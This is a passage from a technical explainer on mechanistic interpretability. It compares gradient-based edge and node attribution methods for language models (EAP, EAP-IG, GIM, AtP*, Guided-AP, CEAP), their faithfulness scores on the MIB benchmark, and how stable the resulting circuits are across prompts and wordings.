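$$D = \sum_y p_{\text{clean}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(y)}{p(y)}$$

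the derivative with respect to the logit of token $y$ is $p(y) - p_{\text{clean}}(y)$. On the clean run the two distributions are the same, so this derivative is zero for every token, and the backward pass carries zeros to every component. All the edge scores are then zero, whatever the edges do. Rounding may leave tiny values in practice, and ranking those would only rank noise.

Exact patching works with the KL divergence because it compares two values of the score and doesn't need its gradient. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific scores such as the logit difference.

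### Gradients from blended prompts

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, takes the receiver's gradient at several points between the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and contrast prompts, the score of an edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{h_v}\mathcal{L}\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

At each of the $m$ steps, the analyst runs the model forward and backward on a blend of the two prompts and collects the gradient at every receiver. The number of passes depends on $m$, not on the number of edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses five steps. With the KL divergence as the score, the last step contributes nothing because it uses the clean prompt, but the other four generally give usable gradients.

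Despite its name, EAP-IG is closer to conductance than to integrated gradients on a single node, because it changes activations throughout the model at once. More steps make its average more precise, but the average doesn't converge to the effect of changing one edge.

In the earlier example with a score of $A+B-AB$, EAP correctly gives zero for each activation. If both activations fall evenly from 1 to 0 as the prompt changes, EAP-IG converges to −0.5 for each, as conductance does. If the score is $AB$ instead, patching either activation changes the score by −1. EAP correctly gives −1 for each, while EAP-IG again converges to −0.5. In both cases, EAP-IG splits the effect of changing both activations together between them. In a real network, activations don't move in straight lines as the embeddings do, so this split is only approximate.

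Another version, EAP-IG-activations, blends the outputs of nodes inside the model. The path is a straight line between the two stored activations, which matches the difference $z'_u - z_u$ in the formula. This version also avoids feeding the model a mixture of "John" and "Mary" that corresponds to no word, but the number of passes grows with the model's depth. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that a method of this kind by Marks and colleagues (2024) performed about as well as blending the embeddings.

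### Testing a circuit

Edge scores only rank edges. To test the circuit they produce, the analyst runs the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its sender's contrast output. If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the others, the input to each component is

$$h_v = \sum_u \big[\,i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u\,\big]$$

Here $z_u$ is the sender's output in this run. It can differ from the clean output because the sender's inputs may carry contrast values.

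Faithfulness puts the result on a common scale. If $m$ is the task score, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, where every edge carries contrast values, then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the contrast run. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit being tested, the faithfulness is 0.75. The value can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

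*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Most circuits had between 30 and 1,000 edges.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Exact patching soon passes 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Pronoun after a profession | EAP and EAP-IG trail exact patching up to 500 edges but still pass 0.8 |
| Later year | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits |
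| Country of a capital | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP fails completely until the circuit has 1,000 edges |
| Category of a word | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with the KL divergence reaches full faithfulness and EAP about half |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the circuit needs. It also selected many heads with no incoming edges. These heads receive only contrast values, so the procedure removes them, and at 100 and 200 edges nothing remained of the circuit. The failure is consistent with earlier findings that gradient estimates are unreliable around this model's first MLP layer.

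Another common test of a circuit is its overlap with one found by hand. EAP and EAP-IG both recovered most of the components in known circuits, but the EAP circuits were often much less faithful. Overlap gives equal weight to all components and edges, so a circuit can match a known one almost everywhere and still be unfaithful because it lacks one essential edge.

Node overlap is also an unreliable guide to faithfulness when comparing circuits from different tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category share 58% of the nodes that appear in either. The category circuit, which is much larger, reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. Over all pairs of tasks, node overlap still correlated with faithfulness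 at 0.86, mainly because faithfulness is easy to predict for pairs with very low or very high overlap.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Leaving out heads that suppress the right answer may offset the effect of leaving out other parts, so the circuit scores as faithful despite lacking both. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tried to reduce this risk by selecting edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that the circuit could also include harmful edges.

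### Two benchmark scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests circuits over a range of sizes. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and the grade-school science questions of the ARC dataset. It uses four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of all edges, the two scores are

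$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It selects edges by signed score, keeping those that most support the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. It selects edges by absolute score, so it does not measure whether a method gets the sign right.

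Edin and colleagues used the benchmark to compare GIM, their modified backward pass, with the other gradient methods. The averages cover eleven combinations of model and task.

| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had the highest CPR of the four gradient methods in every combination. The four are nearly tied on CMD, where GIM and EAP differ by only about 0.002 before rounding. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM does better on CPR because it distinguishes helpful from harmful edges more reliably, an ability that CMD doesn't measure.

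A high CPR isn't evidence of faithfulness in the ordinary sense, though. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would score exactly 1. An average of 2.13 means that the circuits typically gave a much larger logit difference than the full model, because they left out edges that work against the right answer. The area between a curve and 1 is at least the gap between the curve's average and 1, so for these GIM circuits it is at least 1.13 on average, compared with 0.75 for random edges. The circuits show that GIM can find the edges that help produce the right answer, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

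CMD is closer to what most people mean by faithfulness, but Edin and colleagues object to it as well. They argue that a method that correctly finds harmful edges will put them into a small circuit, where they lower $f$ and make the result look worse. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may contain the strongest harmful edges without the many weak helpful ones that balance them in the full model. But as the circuit grows, it has to include the harmful edges to match the model.

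Both scores give small circuits very little weight. Edin and colleagues approximate the integrals by joining the values at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, with straight lines. Circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer contribute 1.4% of the total, while the 20% and 50% circuits contribute 60%. The full model contributes 25%, and its faithfulness is 1 for every method, which explains why random edges score close to 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% would lose only about 0.014 on CMD. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aims for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, since larger ones are hard to interpret, and the near tie on CMD doesn't show which method is best at that size.

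### Accurate effects and faithful circuits

GIM looks much worse when used to estimate how much each head matters. Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with exact patching of single heads and found that its top-5 error was larger than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the error was 55% for GIM and 18% for attribution patching. GIM also found fewer of the truly most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 22 percentage points. They conclude that accuracy for edges in a circuit and accuracy for single components are distinct objectives.

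The evidence against GIM is incomplete. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang themselves found that GIM lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so its larger errors may be concentrated on the heads with the largest effects. They also say they followed the public code, but they describe only the change to the softmax, not the frozen normalization or the halved gradients. If they left those out, they tested only part of the method.

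Still, the two findings are compatible, because patching one head changes a single activation in an otherwise clean run, while testing a circuit changes everything outside the circuit at once. When the circuit is small, almost all of the model's edges therefore carry contrast values. Suppose a model relies on four edges. A and B carry the same information, and either one is enough to add 3 to the logit difference. C adds 0.5, and D subtracts 1. The full model has a logit difference of 2.5, and the empty circuit has zero.

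| Edge | Effect of patching it alone | Share of the joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.5 |
| B | 0 | −1.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A perfect estimator of single-edge effects gives the scores in the middle column. Selecting the two edges with the largest absolute scores gives a circuit of C and D, with a faithfulness of −0.2. A method that estimates joint effects selects A and B, with a faithfulness of 1.2. Measured against exact patching, its scores for A and B are each wrong by 1.5, even though these edges make its circuit work.

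The same example shows how CPR and CMD can rank circuits differently. Adding C to A and B gives a faithfulness of 1.4, while adding D gives 0.8. The first circuit scores higher on CPR, but the second scores better on CMD because it is closer to the full model.

The size of the scores also affects the two tests differently. Multiplying all of a method's scores by the same positive number leaves its circuits unchanged, because only the order and sign of the scores determine which edges are included. The same change would alter the top-5 error a great deal. But scale can't fully explain GIM's results, since GIM also ranked the important heads less well.

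Some of the best evidence for this account comes from exact edge patching, which Edin and colleagues report for three combinations. For the same three, they also report an ensemble from a 2025 MIB shared task. The ensemble combines EAP-IG with an edge mask learned by gradient descent.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI: CPR / CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI: CPR / CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice: CPR / CMD |
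|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.24 / 0.02 | 2.02 / 0.02 | 2.47 / 0.10 |
| Ensemble with a learned mask | 2.23 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.03 | 1.22 / 0.04 |

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, circuits chosen using exact edge effects had a far worse CMD than circuits chosen using EAP's rough estimates of those effects. Accurate single-edge effects are therefore not enough to make a circuit faithful. The evidence covers only three combinations, and exact patching did very well on GPT-2 Small, so the size of the problem probably depends on how much redundancy the model has.

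*Have Faith in Faithfulness* had found a similar pattern for EAP-IG, whose scores were not consistently closer to the exact effects than EAP's. EAP-IG's scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, but they ranked the full list of edges less accurately by Kendall's measure. They ranked edges better only among roughly the top 50, where mistakes harm a circuit most.

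### Newer methods

Zhang and Wang report that the second-order correction also works on edges, improving the benchmark's faithfulness scores as well as the estimates for single heads. On GPT-2 Small with 100 examples, EAP scored all edges in 1.6 seconds, EAP-IG in 4.9, and the second-order versions in 4.5 to 5.8. Measuring the faithfulness of the resulting circuits took another 12 to 24 minutes whichever method produced the scores, so for a model of this size the few extra seconds are a poor reason to prefer plain EAP.

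In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits depend too much on how researchers construct contrast prompts, and propose Spectral Circuit Analysis, which uses paraphrases of the same prompt instead. For each example, the method averages the gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases, which tends to cancel the effects of particular wordings. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions that these averaged gradients share within each attention or MLP layer. A head or weight matrix ranks high if the layer's gradients point in similar directions across examples and that head or matrix accounts for a large part of the shared directions.

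On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, they report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, the ten highest-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the known circuit, but this overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Their main test differs from MIB's because it replaces the highest-ranked units with contrast activations and measures how quickly the task score moves away from its clean value. This tests whether the units are necessary, not whether they are sufficient, and the evaluation still needs contrast prompts.

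The method ranks units rather than edges, so it can't show which head supplies another head's query. It represents each head only by its value and output weights, so their gradient doesn't pass through the head's own softmax. This avoids one source of saturation, but the gradient still passes through the attention of later heads, where a saturated softmax can hide an important unit.

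## Checking the estimates with exact patches, on one prompt and across many

Verification patches the nodes with the largest estimates one at a time. This exposes false positives but can't detect an important node ranked near the bottom of the list. After patching the top $K$ nodes, Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the rest to find an upper bound on the largest effect among them. An analyst who only wants some strong candidates can skip this second check.

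### Inferring one node's effect from random subsets

In each run of the subset test, the analyst includes every remaining node with a small probability $p$, patches all the included nodes at once and records the change in the score. If $\eta$ is the set of nodes patched in one run and $I(\eta)$ is the change, the estimate for node $n$ is

$$\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n) = \operatorname{mean}\{I(\eta) : n \in \eta\} - \operatorname{mean}\{I(\eta) : n \notin \eta\}$$

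If the score changes by −0.31 on average when a run includes the node and by −0.11 when it doesn't, the estimate is −0.20. Each run contributes to every node's estimate, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

This works exactly if effects are additive, meaning that patching a set of nodes changes the score by the sum of their separate effects. The other nodes then appear equally often in both groups of runs, and their contributions cancel on average. Real nodes interact. If patching nodes $n$ and $n'$ together adds an extra $\sigma_{nn'}$ to the sum of their effects, Kramár and colleagues show that the estimate has the expected value

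$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n)\big] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \ne n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

Suppose either of two nodes is enough to preserve the answer, so patching one has no effect and patching both lowers the score by 3. With $p = 0.01$, the estimated effect of each node is −0.03, close to the true single-node effect of zero. The subset test therefore misses redundant mechanisms, just as single-node patching does.

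A small $p$ keeps the bias low, but the bias can add up when a node interacts with many others. A thousand interactions of 0.02 each would shift the estimate by 0.2 at $p = 0.01$. Kramár and colleagues tried probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, after early tests in which larger values consistently did worse. A ten-token prompt in Pythia-12B has about 7.4 million neuron nodes, so even $p = 0.01$ would patch about 74,000 of them in each run. Additivity is worth testing directly by individually patching some of the nodes with the largest subset estimates.

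### Reading the confidence bound

The subset estimates are noisy, so the bound has to allow for chance. For a node with estimate $\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n)$ and standard error $\text{SE}_n$, the diagnostic tests the hypothesis that the true effect is at least $\theta$ in size, using

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n)|}{\text{SE}_n}$$

A large $t_n$ means a node with an effect of $\theta$ would rarely produce an estimate as small as the one observed. The test is a one-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the runs with and without the node to have different variances. The 99% bound is the smallest $\theta$ that the test rejects at the 1% level for every remaining node. With many runs, this is roughly the largest $|\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n)| + 2.33\,\text{SE}_n$ over those nodes.

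The bound needs no correction for the number of nodes, because it requires every node to pass. If a node's true effect were $\theta$, its test would wrongly reject that value at most 1% of the time.

Suppose a million nodes remain, $p$ is 0.01, and the score change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives the approximate 99% bound when none of the nodes matters and when one has an effect of 0.10.

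| Runs | Runs that include a given node | Standard error | Bound, no node matters | Bound, one effect of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 0.115 |
| 400,000 | 4,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.107 |

With 10,000 runs, the two cases look alike, because among a million nodes with no effect, the most extreme estimate is almost five standard errors from zero by chance. With more runs, the bound keeps falling if no node was missed, but levels off just above 0.10 if one was. In that case, the node that keeps the bound from falling further is the obvious one to patch next.

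After setting aside the top 1,024 nodes in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that the bound for a single prompt pair settled near the largest false negative fairly early. For a distribution of prompts with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs.

The bound applies only to the largest single effect, so a bound of 0.023 still allows a thousand missed nodes with effects of 0.02 each. It also assumes that the subset estimates are roughly unbiased and normally distributed, without much skew. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold when they inspected the data, but suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the runs instead of assuming a normal distribution, may be more reliable.

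Leaving the verified nodes out of the subsets tightens the bound. At $p = 0.01$, a node with an effect of 5 alone would contribute a standard deviation of about 0.5 to the run results, more than all the other nodes together in this example.

The paper's description of the diagnostic contains two errors. The search described in the appendix finds the largest $\theta$ that passes, but every value above the bound also passes, so it should find the smallest, as the main text says. The formula for the standard deviation subtracts the squared mean once instead of once per run, which overstates the standard deviation unless the mean is zero.

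### Using exact patches to correct the other estimates

In ordinary verification, each exact patch improves the estimate for one node. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, also uses it to learn about errors at nodes that nobody patches. On one prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient estimate $g_i$ for each node.
2. Sort the nodes by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw a pilot sample equally from all eight.
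3. Patch the pilot nodes and take the median of their errors $e_i = \Delta_i - g_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the measured effect.
4. Spend the remaining patches on the nodes with the largest estimates.
5. Report the measured effect for every patched node and $g_i$ plus the median error for the rest.

The median pilot error is the constant shift that minimizes the mean absolute error on the pilot, and a few extreme nodes hardly affect it. If the pilot errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.50, the median is 0.03 and the mean is −0.076. Adding the mean would shift most estimates in the wrong direction.

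The main test covered all 14,336 neurons in each of three MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, on 100 prompts per task. Guided-AP used 256 exact patches per layer, 64 of them for the pilot. The baseline had the same running time but patched only the nodes with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's mean absolute error was 17% lower than the baseline's on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. Guided-AP beat the baseline on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task.

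These are reductions in an error that was already small. On a smaller set of 30 prompts per task, the relative AP errors were:

| Task | Gradient alone | Largest estimates patched | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.47% | 1.29% | 0.95% |
| Factual completion | 1.83% | 1.73% | 1.23% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.40% | 0.91% | 0.72% |

Guided-AP and the baseline both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction improved the many small estimates rather than finding important neurons the baseline had missed. Adding the same shift to every estimate can't recover an isolated false negative. If a node has an effect of −0.88 and an estimate of −0.02, adding 0.003 leaves the estimate near zero. Guided-AP is therefore useful when the analyst needs accurate effect sizes for a whole layer, but the subset bound is still the right check for missed nodes.

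Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the shared error came only from rounding in the final logits. When they recomputed the exact effects with 64-bit logits but kept the original estimates, the advantage on Gemma-2-9B shrank to between 10% and 23%. Using 64-bit values for the pilot as well restored it to between 16% and 25%. Rounding in the final logits affected the fitted shift but wasn't the main cause of the shared error.

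### When the common shift fails

Each patch used on a pilot node leaves one fewer for the nodes at the top of the list. The correction therefore helps only if most of the unpatched nodes have errors with the same sign and those errors are close enough together for a small pilot to estimate their median well. On Gemma-2-9B, the fitted shift achieved 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best possible shift.

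The pilot also has to be representative. Zhang and colleagues tried computing the median error from the 256 nodes with the largest estimates, which would have made a separate pilot unnecessary. This raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. Nodes with large estimates have different errors from ordinary nodes, so their median error poorly represents the rest.

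The best method also depends on the accuracy needed. On IOI prompts with Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reached an average error below 1% about eight times faster than ordinary verification. On subject-verb agreement, 32 ordinary patches reached that target in a third of the time Guided-AP took. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not reach that target within its fixed budget.

The gains carried over to larger models, at 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. These tests covered only neurons, so they don't show whether queries and keys share a common error. Saturation gives some reason to doubt that they do, because it produces large errors at particular nodes.

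### Correcting averages over many prompts

Another version of Guided-AP is for analyzing many prompts from the same task. It patches some nodes exactly on a set of calibration prompts and calculates each node's average error. On new prompts, it averages the node's gradient estimates and adds that stored error, without further patches.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 50 calibration prompts and 100 new ones. The table compares the corrected averages with uncorrected gradient averages. The percentages are not comparable with the 17% to 26% reductions for neurons, which were measured against a stronger baseline, ordinary verification.

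| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | 75% less error | 79% less error |
| Subject-verb agreement | 19% less error | 25% less error |
| IOI | 5% more error | 52% more error |

The large reductions on factual completion came from correcting only 13% to 18% of the heads, because the procedure never patched the others during calibration. The gains on subject-verb agreement were not reliable after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The correction was not shown to help find the top ten heads on any task.

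The failure on Qwen2.5's IOI prompts probably comes from how the procedure chose its calibration patches. On each prompt, it prioritized heads with large estimates, so it mostly measured a head on prompts where that head seemed important. Suppose a head's error is −0.4 on those prompts, a fifth of the total, and zero on the others. Its average error is −0.08, but the calibration patches give −0.4. Correcting the average estimate by −0.4 instead of −0.08 leaves an error four times as large as before.

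In general, the correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Choosing at random the calibration prompts for each head would remove this selection bias.

Learning the corrections also takes compute. In the settings where the corrections helped, Zhang and colleagues project that an analysis needs about 500 to 2,700 prompts before the corrections save as much compute as the calibration used. With 100 prompts, ordinary verification was better in every setting.

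The calibration data can also be used to choose which heads to verify on later prompts, but the results were mixed. In analyses of 10,000 prompts with 16 exact patches each, this lowered the error on IOI prompts by 12% for Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% for Qwen2.5. It also raised both models' error on factual completion, where the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors.

### Opposite effects on different prompts

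To combine results across prompts, an analyst has to choose between averaging the signed effects and averaging their absolute values. Suppose patching a node changes the score by +1 on one prompt and −1 on another. The signed average is zero, which makes the node look irrelevant. The average absolute effect is 1, the same as for a node that changes the score by +1 on both prompts.

Small errors make the problem worse. If the true effects are +1.0 and −0.8, their signed average is +0.1. Gradient estimates of +0.9 and −0.9 are each off by only 0.1, but their signed average is zero. Their average absolute value is 0.9.

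Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging their estimates for this reason. They report that effects of opposite sign occur frequently across IOI prompts, and measure this with a cancellation ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_p I_p(n)\right|}{\sum_p |I_p(n)|}$$

Here $I_p(n)$ is the node's effect on prompt $p$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of +1.0 and −0.8, it is 0.89.

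The signed average shows whether a node pushes the score in a consistent direction, and the absolute average shows how much the node matters on a typical prompt. The paper's formal definition of a node's true contribution is the absolute value of the signed average. The average absolute estimate can be much larger than this, so some nodes rank too high, but patching them on the same prompts reveals the difference.

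The choice also affects the subset bound. With many prompts, each run draws a random prompt pair as well as a random set of nodes, and the estimator averages signed changes. The bound limits the size of a node's signed average effect, so it can be close to zero even when a missed node has effects of +1 and −1 that cancel across prompts.

Both averages tend to miss a node that matters on only a few prompts. A node with an effect of 3 on one prompt in thirty and none on the others has an average effect of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues found a few such nodes, which responded to only one name in the IOI prompts. An analyst who wants to find such nodes should also look at each node's largest effects on individual prompts.

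### AtP* on random and repeated prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on two sets of related prompts as well as on single prompt pairs, again measuring how much compute verified recall took in Pythia models.

| Prompts | Number of pairs | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, one pair | 1 | Queries, keys, values and head outputs |
| Barcelona and Beijing | 1 | Neurons |
| Unrelated text fragments | 1 | Both sets, tested separately |
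| IOI with six names | 120 | Queries, keys, values and head outputs |
| Choosing "a" or "an" | 100 | Neurons |

The 120 IOI pairs cover every way of choosing names from a list of six, with two for the clean prompt and a third for the contrast prompt. In the a/an task, each prompt ends with a request to pick up an object, cut off just before the article. The clean prompt has one of ten objects that take "a", such as a boat, and the contrast prompt has one of ten that take "an", such as an apple. The smaller models did badly without examples, so each prompt also includes two completed requests.

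Attribution patching still worked well on both sets of related prompts, and the QK fix improved it further on the 120 IOI pairs. The fix probably helped because the IOI prompts all have the same structure, so a head whose attention is saturated on one will often be saturated on the others. Averaging over prompts can't correct an estimate that is too small on all of them.

GradDrop helped less, because cancellation varies more between pairs. Suppose a neuron has an effect of 0.5 on each of ten pairs, and cancellation reduces its estimate to zero on one of them. If the other nine estimates are accurate, the average is 0.45, so the neuron's rank hardly changes. On a single pair, the same cancellation could make the neuron appear to have no effect. GradDrop still needs extra backward passes on every pair, even though averaging leaves little error for it to correct.

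For many prompts, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the QK fix alone for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These results can't show whether neurons or attention nodes are easier to estimate over many prompts, because the attention nodes were tested on IOI and the neurons on a/an, so any difference could come from the task. The only comparison of the compute needed for both kinds of node used a single pair of unrelated text fragments. The a/an task also doesn't test the QK fix, because the fix leaves neuron estimates unchanged.

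Patching 1,024 nodes on all 120 IOI pairs takes 122,880 forward passes. The subset test makes checking many prompts more practical because each run can use a different pair, so no pair needs a full sweep. Kramár and colleagues found that it takes substantially less compute than patching every node on every pair.

### Resampling the prompts

If the same method selects different nodes or edges from two samples of similar prompts, the analyst can't tell which set to trust. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this problem for EAP-IG on IOI, subject-verb agreement and a task that involves choosing a later year, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each resampling test, they drew 100 new datasets with replacement from the original prompts and repeated the whole procedure on each.

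Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on individual IOI prompts, and found that the effects varied a great deal from one prompt to another. This variation can't come from the gradient approximation, because exact patching doesn't use one. They conclude that the approximations add further noise, and that selecting edges from the averaged scores turns small changes in the data or settings into very different circuits.

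An average over many prompts can be reliable even when an edge's effect varies between them. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts, its average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only about 0.01. The set of edges selected for a circuit can still be unstable if many edges have scores close to the cutoff. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have a Jaccard index (the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit) of 0.67, but the 20 edges that differ in each might all have nearly the same score.

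Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. It multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path, as if the activation changed by the same amount at every step. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change that actually occurs in that step:

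$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(x^k)\cdot\big(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\big)$$

Here $x^k$ is the blended input at step $k$ and $a^k$ is the activation it produces.

The weighting can change how activations rank. Suppose the score is $y_1^2 + 0.9\,y_2$. As the input moves from one prompt to the other, a variable $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, with $y_1 = \alpha^2$ and $y_2 = \alpha$. The first term raises the score by 1 and the second by 0.9. With many steps, CEAP gives exactly these values, while EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.9 and so ranks the activations in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always preserves the order when the score is a sum of separate terms. When activations interact, CEAP can still differ from patching one at a time, as conductance did in the earlier example with $A + B - AB$.

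The comparison used four samples of 1,000 prompts from each task, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. This suggests that some of EAP-IG's instability comes from the estimator. A more stable method isn't necessarily more accurate, since it could return the same wrong ranking every time.

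### Rewording the prompts

Rewording a prompt changes the computation the model has to perform, so circuits could differ even if the estimates were perfect. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts written with several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

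They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that averaging over templates can't produce one complete circuit for the task. The evidence is suggestive, but the edge scores are gradient estimates, and a template that saturates a head's attention could change those scores more than it changes the exact effects. Patching the edges that appear in only one group's circuits, on prompts from both groups, would test whether the circuits actually differ.

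In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied individual examples of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the nodes selected in at least half of the examples. They measured how much of each example's selection belonged to this circuit. They also measured how much more accuracy the model lost when they set a task's own circuit to zero than when they set another task's circuit to zero.

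| Nodes, scored with EAP-IG | Median share in the common circuit | Extra accuracy lost from a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers were therefore consistent between examples but hardly specific to a task. Many of their nodes were MLP layers that seem necessary for almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 nodes common to all six tasks were whole MLP layers.

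Few neurons recurred across examples, but those that did usually mattered much more for their own task than for the others. IOI was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on that task.

The low figure for neurons may come partly from the 10% cutoff, so it doesn't mean that the model uses a new mechanism for every example. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000, and many of them may have tiny effects whose order changes easily. But neurons remained much less consistent than heads and MLP layers at every circuit size tested, so the cutoff can't be the whole explanation.

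Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP). For heads and MLP layers, the RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Both methods used the same examples, so differences between prompts can't explain why the methods disagreed.

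### Separating estimation error from changes in mechanism

A gradient estimate on one prompt is the sum of the exact effect and an error. If $\mu$ is a node's average effect over the task and $b$ is its average error, the estimate on prompt $p$ is

$$\hat I_p = \mu + b + (I_p - \mu) + (\epsilon_p - b)$$

where $I_p$ is the exact effect on that prompt and $\epsilon_p$ is the error. Averaging over more prompts shrinks the terms in brackets but leaves $b$ unchanged.

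Suppose the effect averages 0.50 and the error averages −0.20, and the two vary independently between prompts with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. The average estimate over 1,000 prompts is then 0.30, with a standard error of 0.01. Resampling the prompts would make this average look reliable, although it is 40% too small.

Zhang and colleagues found persistent errors of this kind in the attention heads of the two Qwen models. The heads' errors on one half of the calibration prompts correlated with their errors on the other half at 0.57 to 0.81. This persistence lets Guided-AP correct averages, but bootstrap resampling doesn't reveal such errors because it measures how sensitive the estimates are to the choice of prompts, not how well they agree with exact patching.

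A practical way to separate the two sources is to choose some nodes whose estimates or circuit membership differ between wordings and some whose estimates agree, then patch each node exactly on several prompts of each wording. Patching 50 nodes on 20 prompts for each of two wordings takes 2,000 forward passes.

| Exact effects in the two wordings | Estimates in the two wordings | Likely explanation |
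|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | The estimation error depends on the wording |
| Different | Different in the same way | The node's role really changes |
| Different | Similar | The estimator misses a real change |
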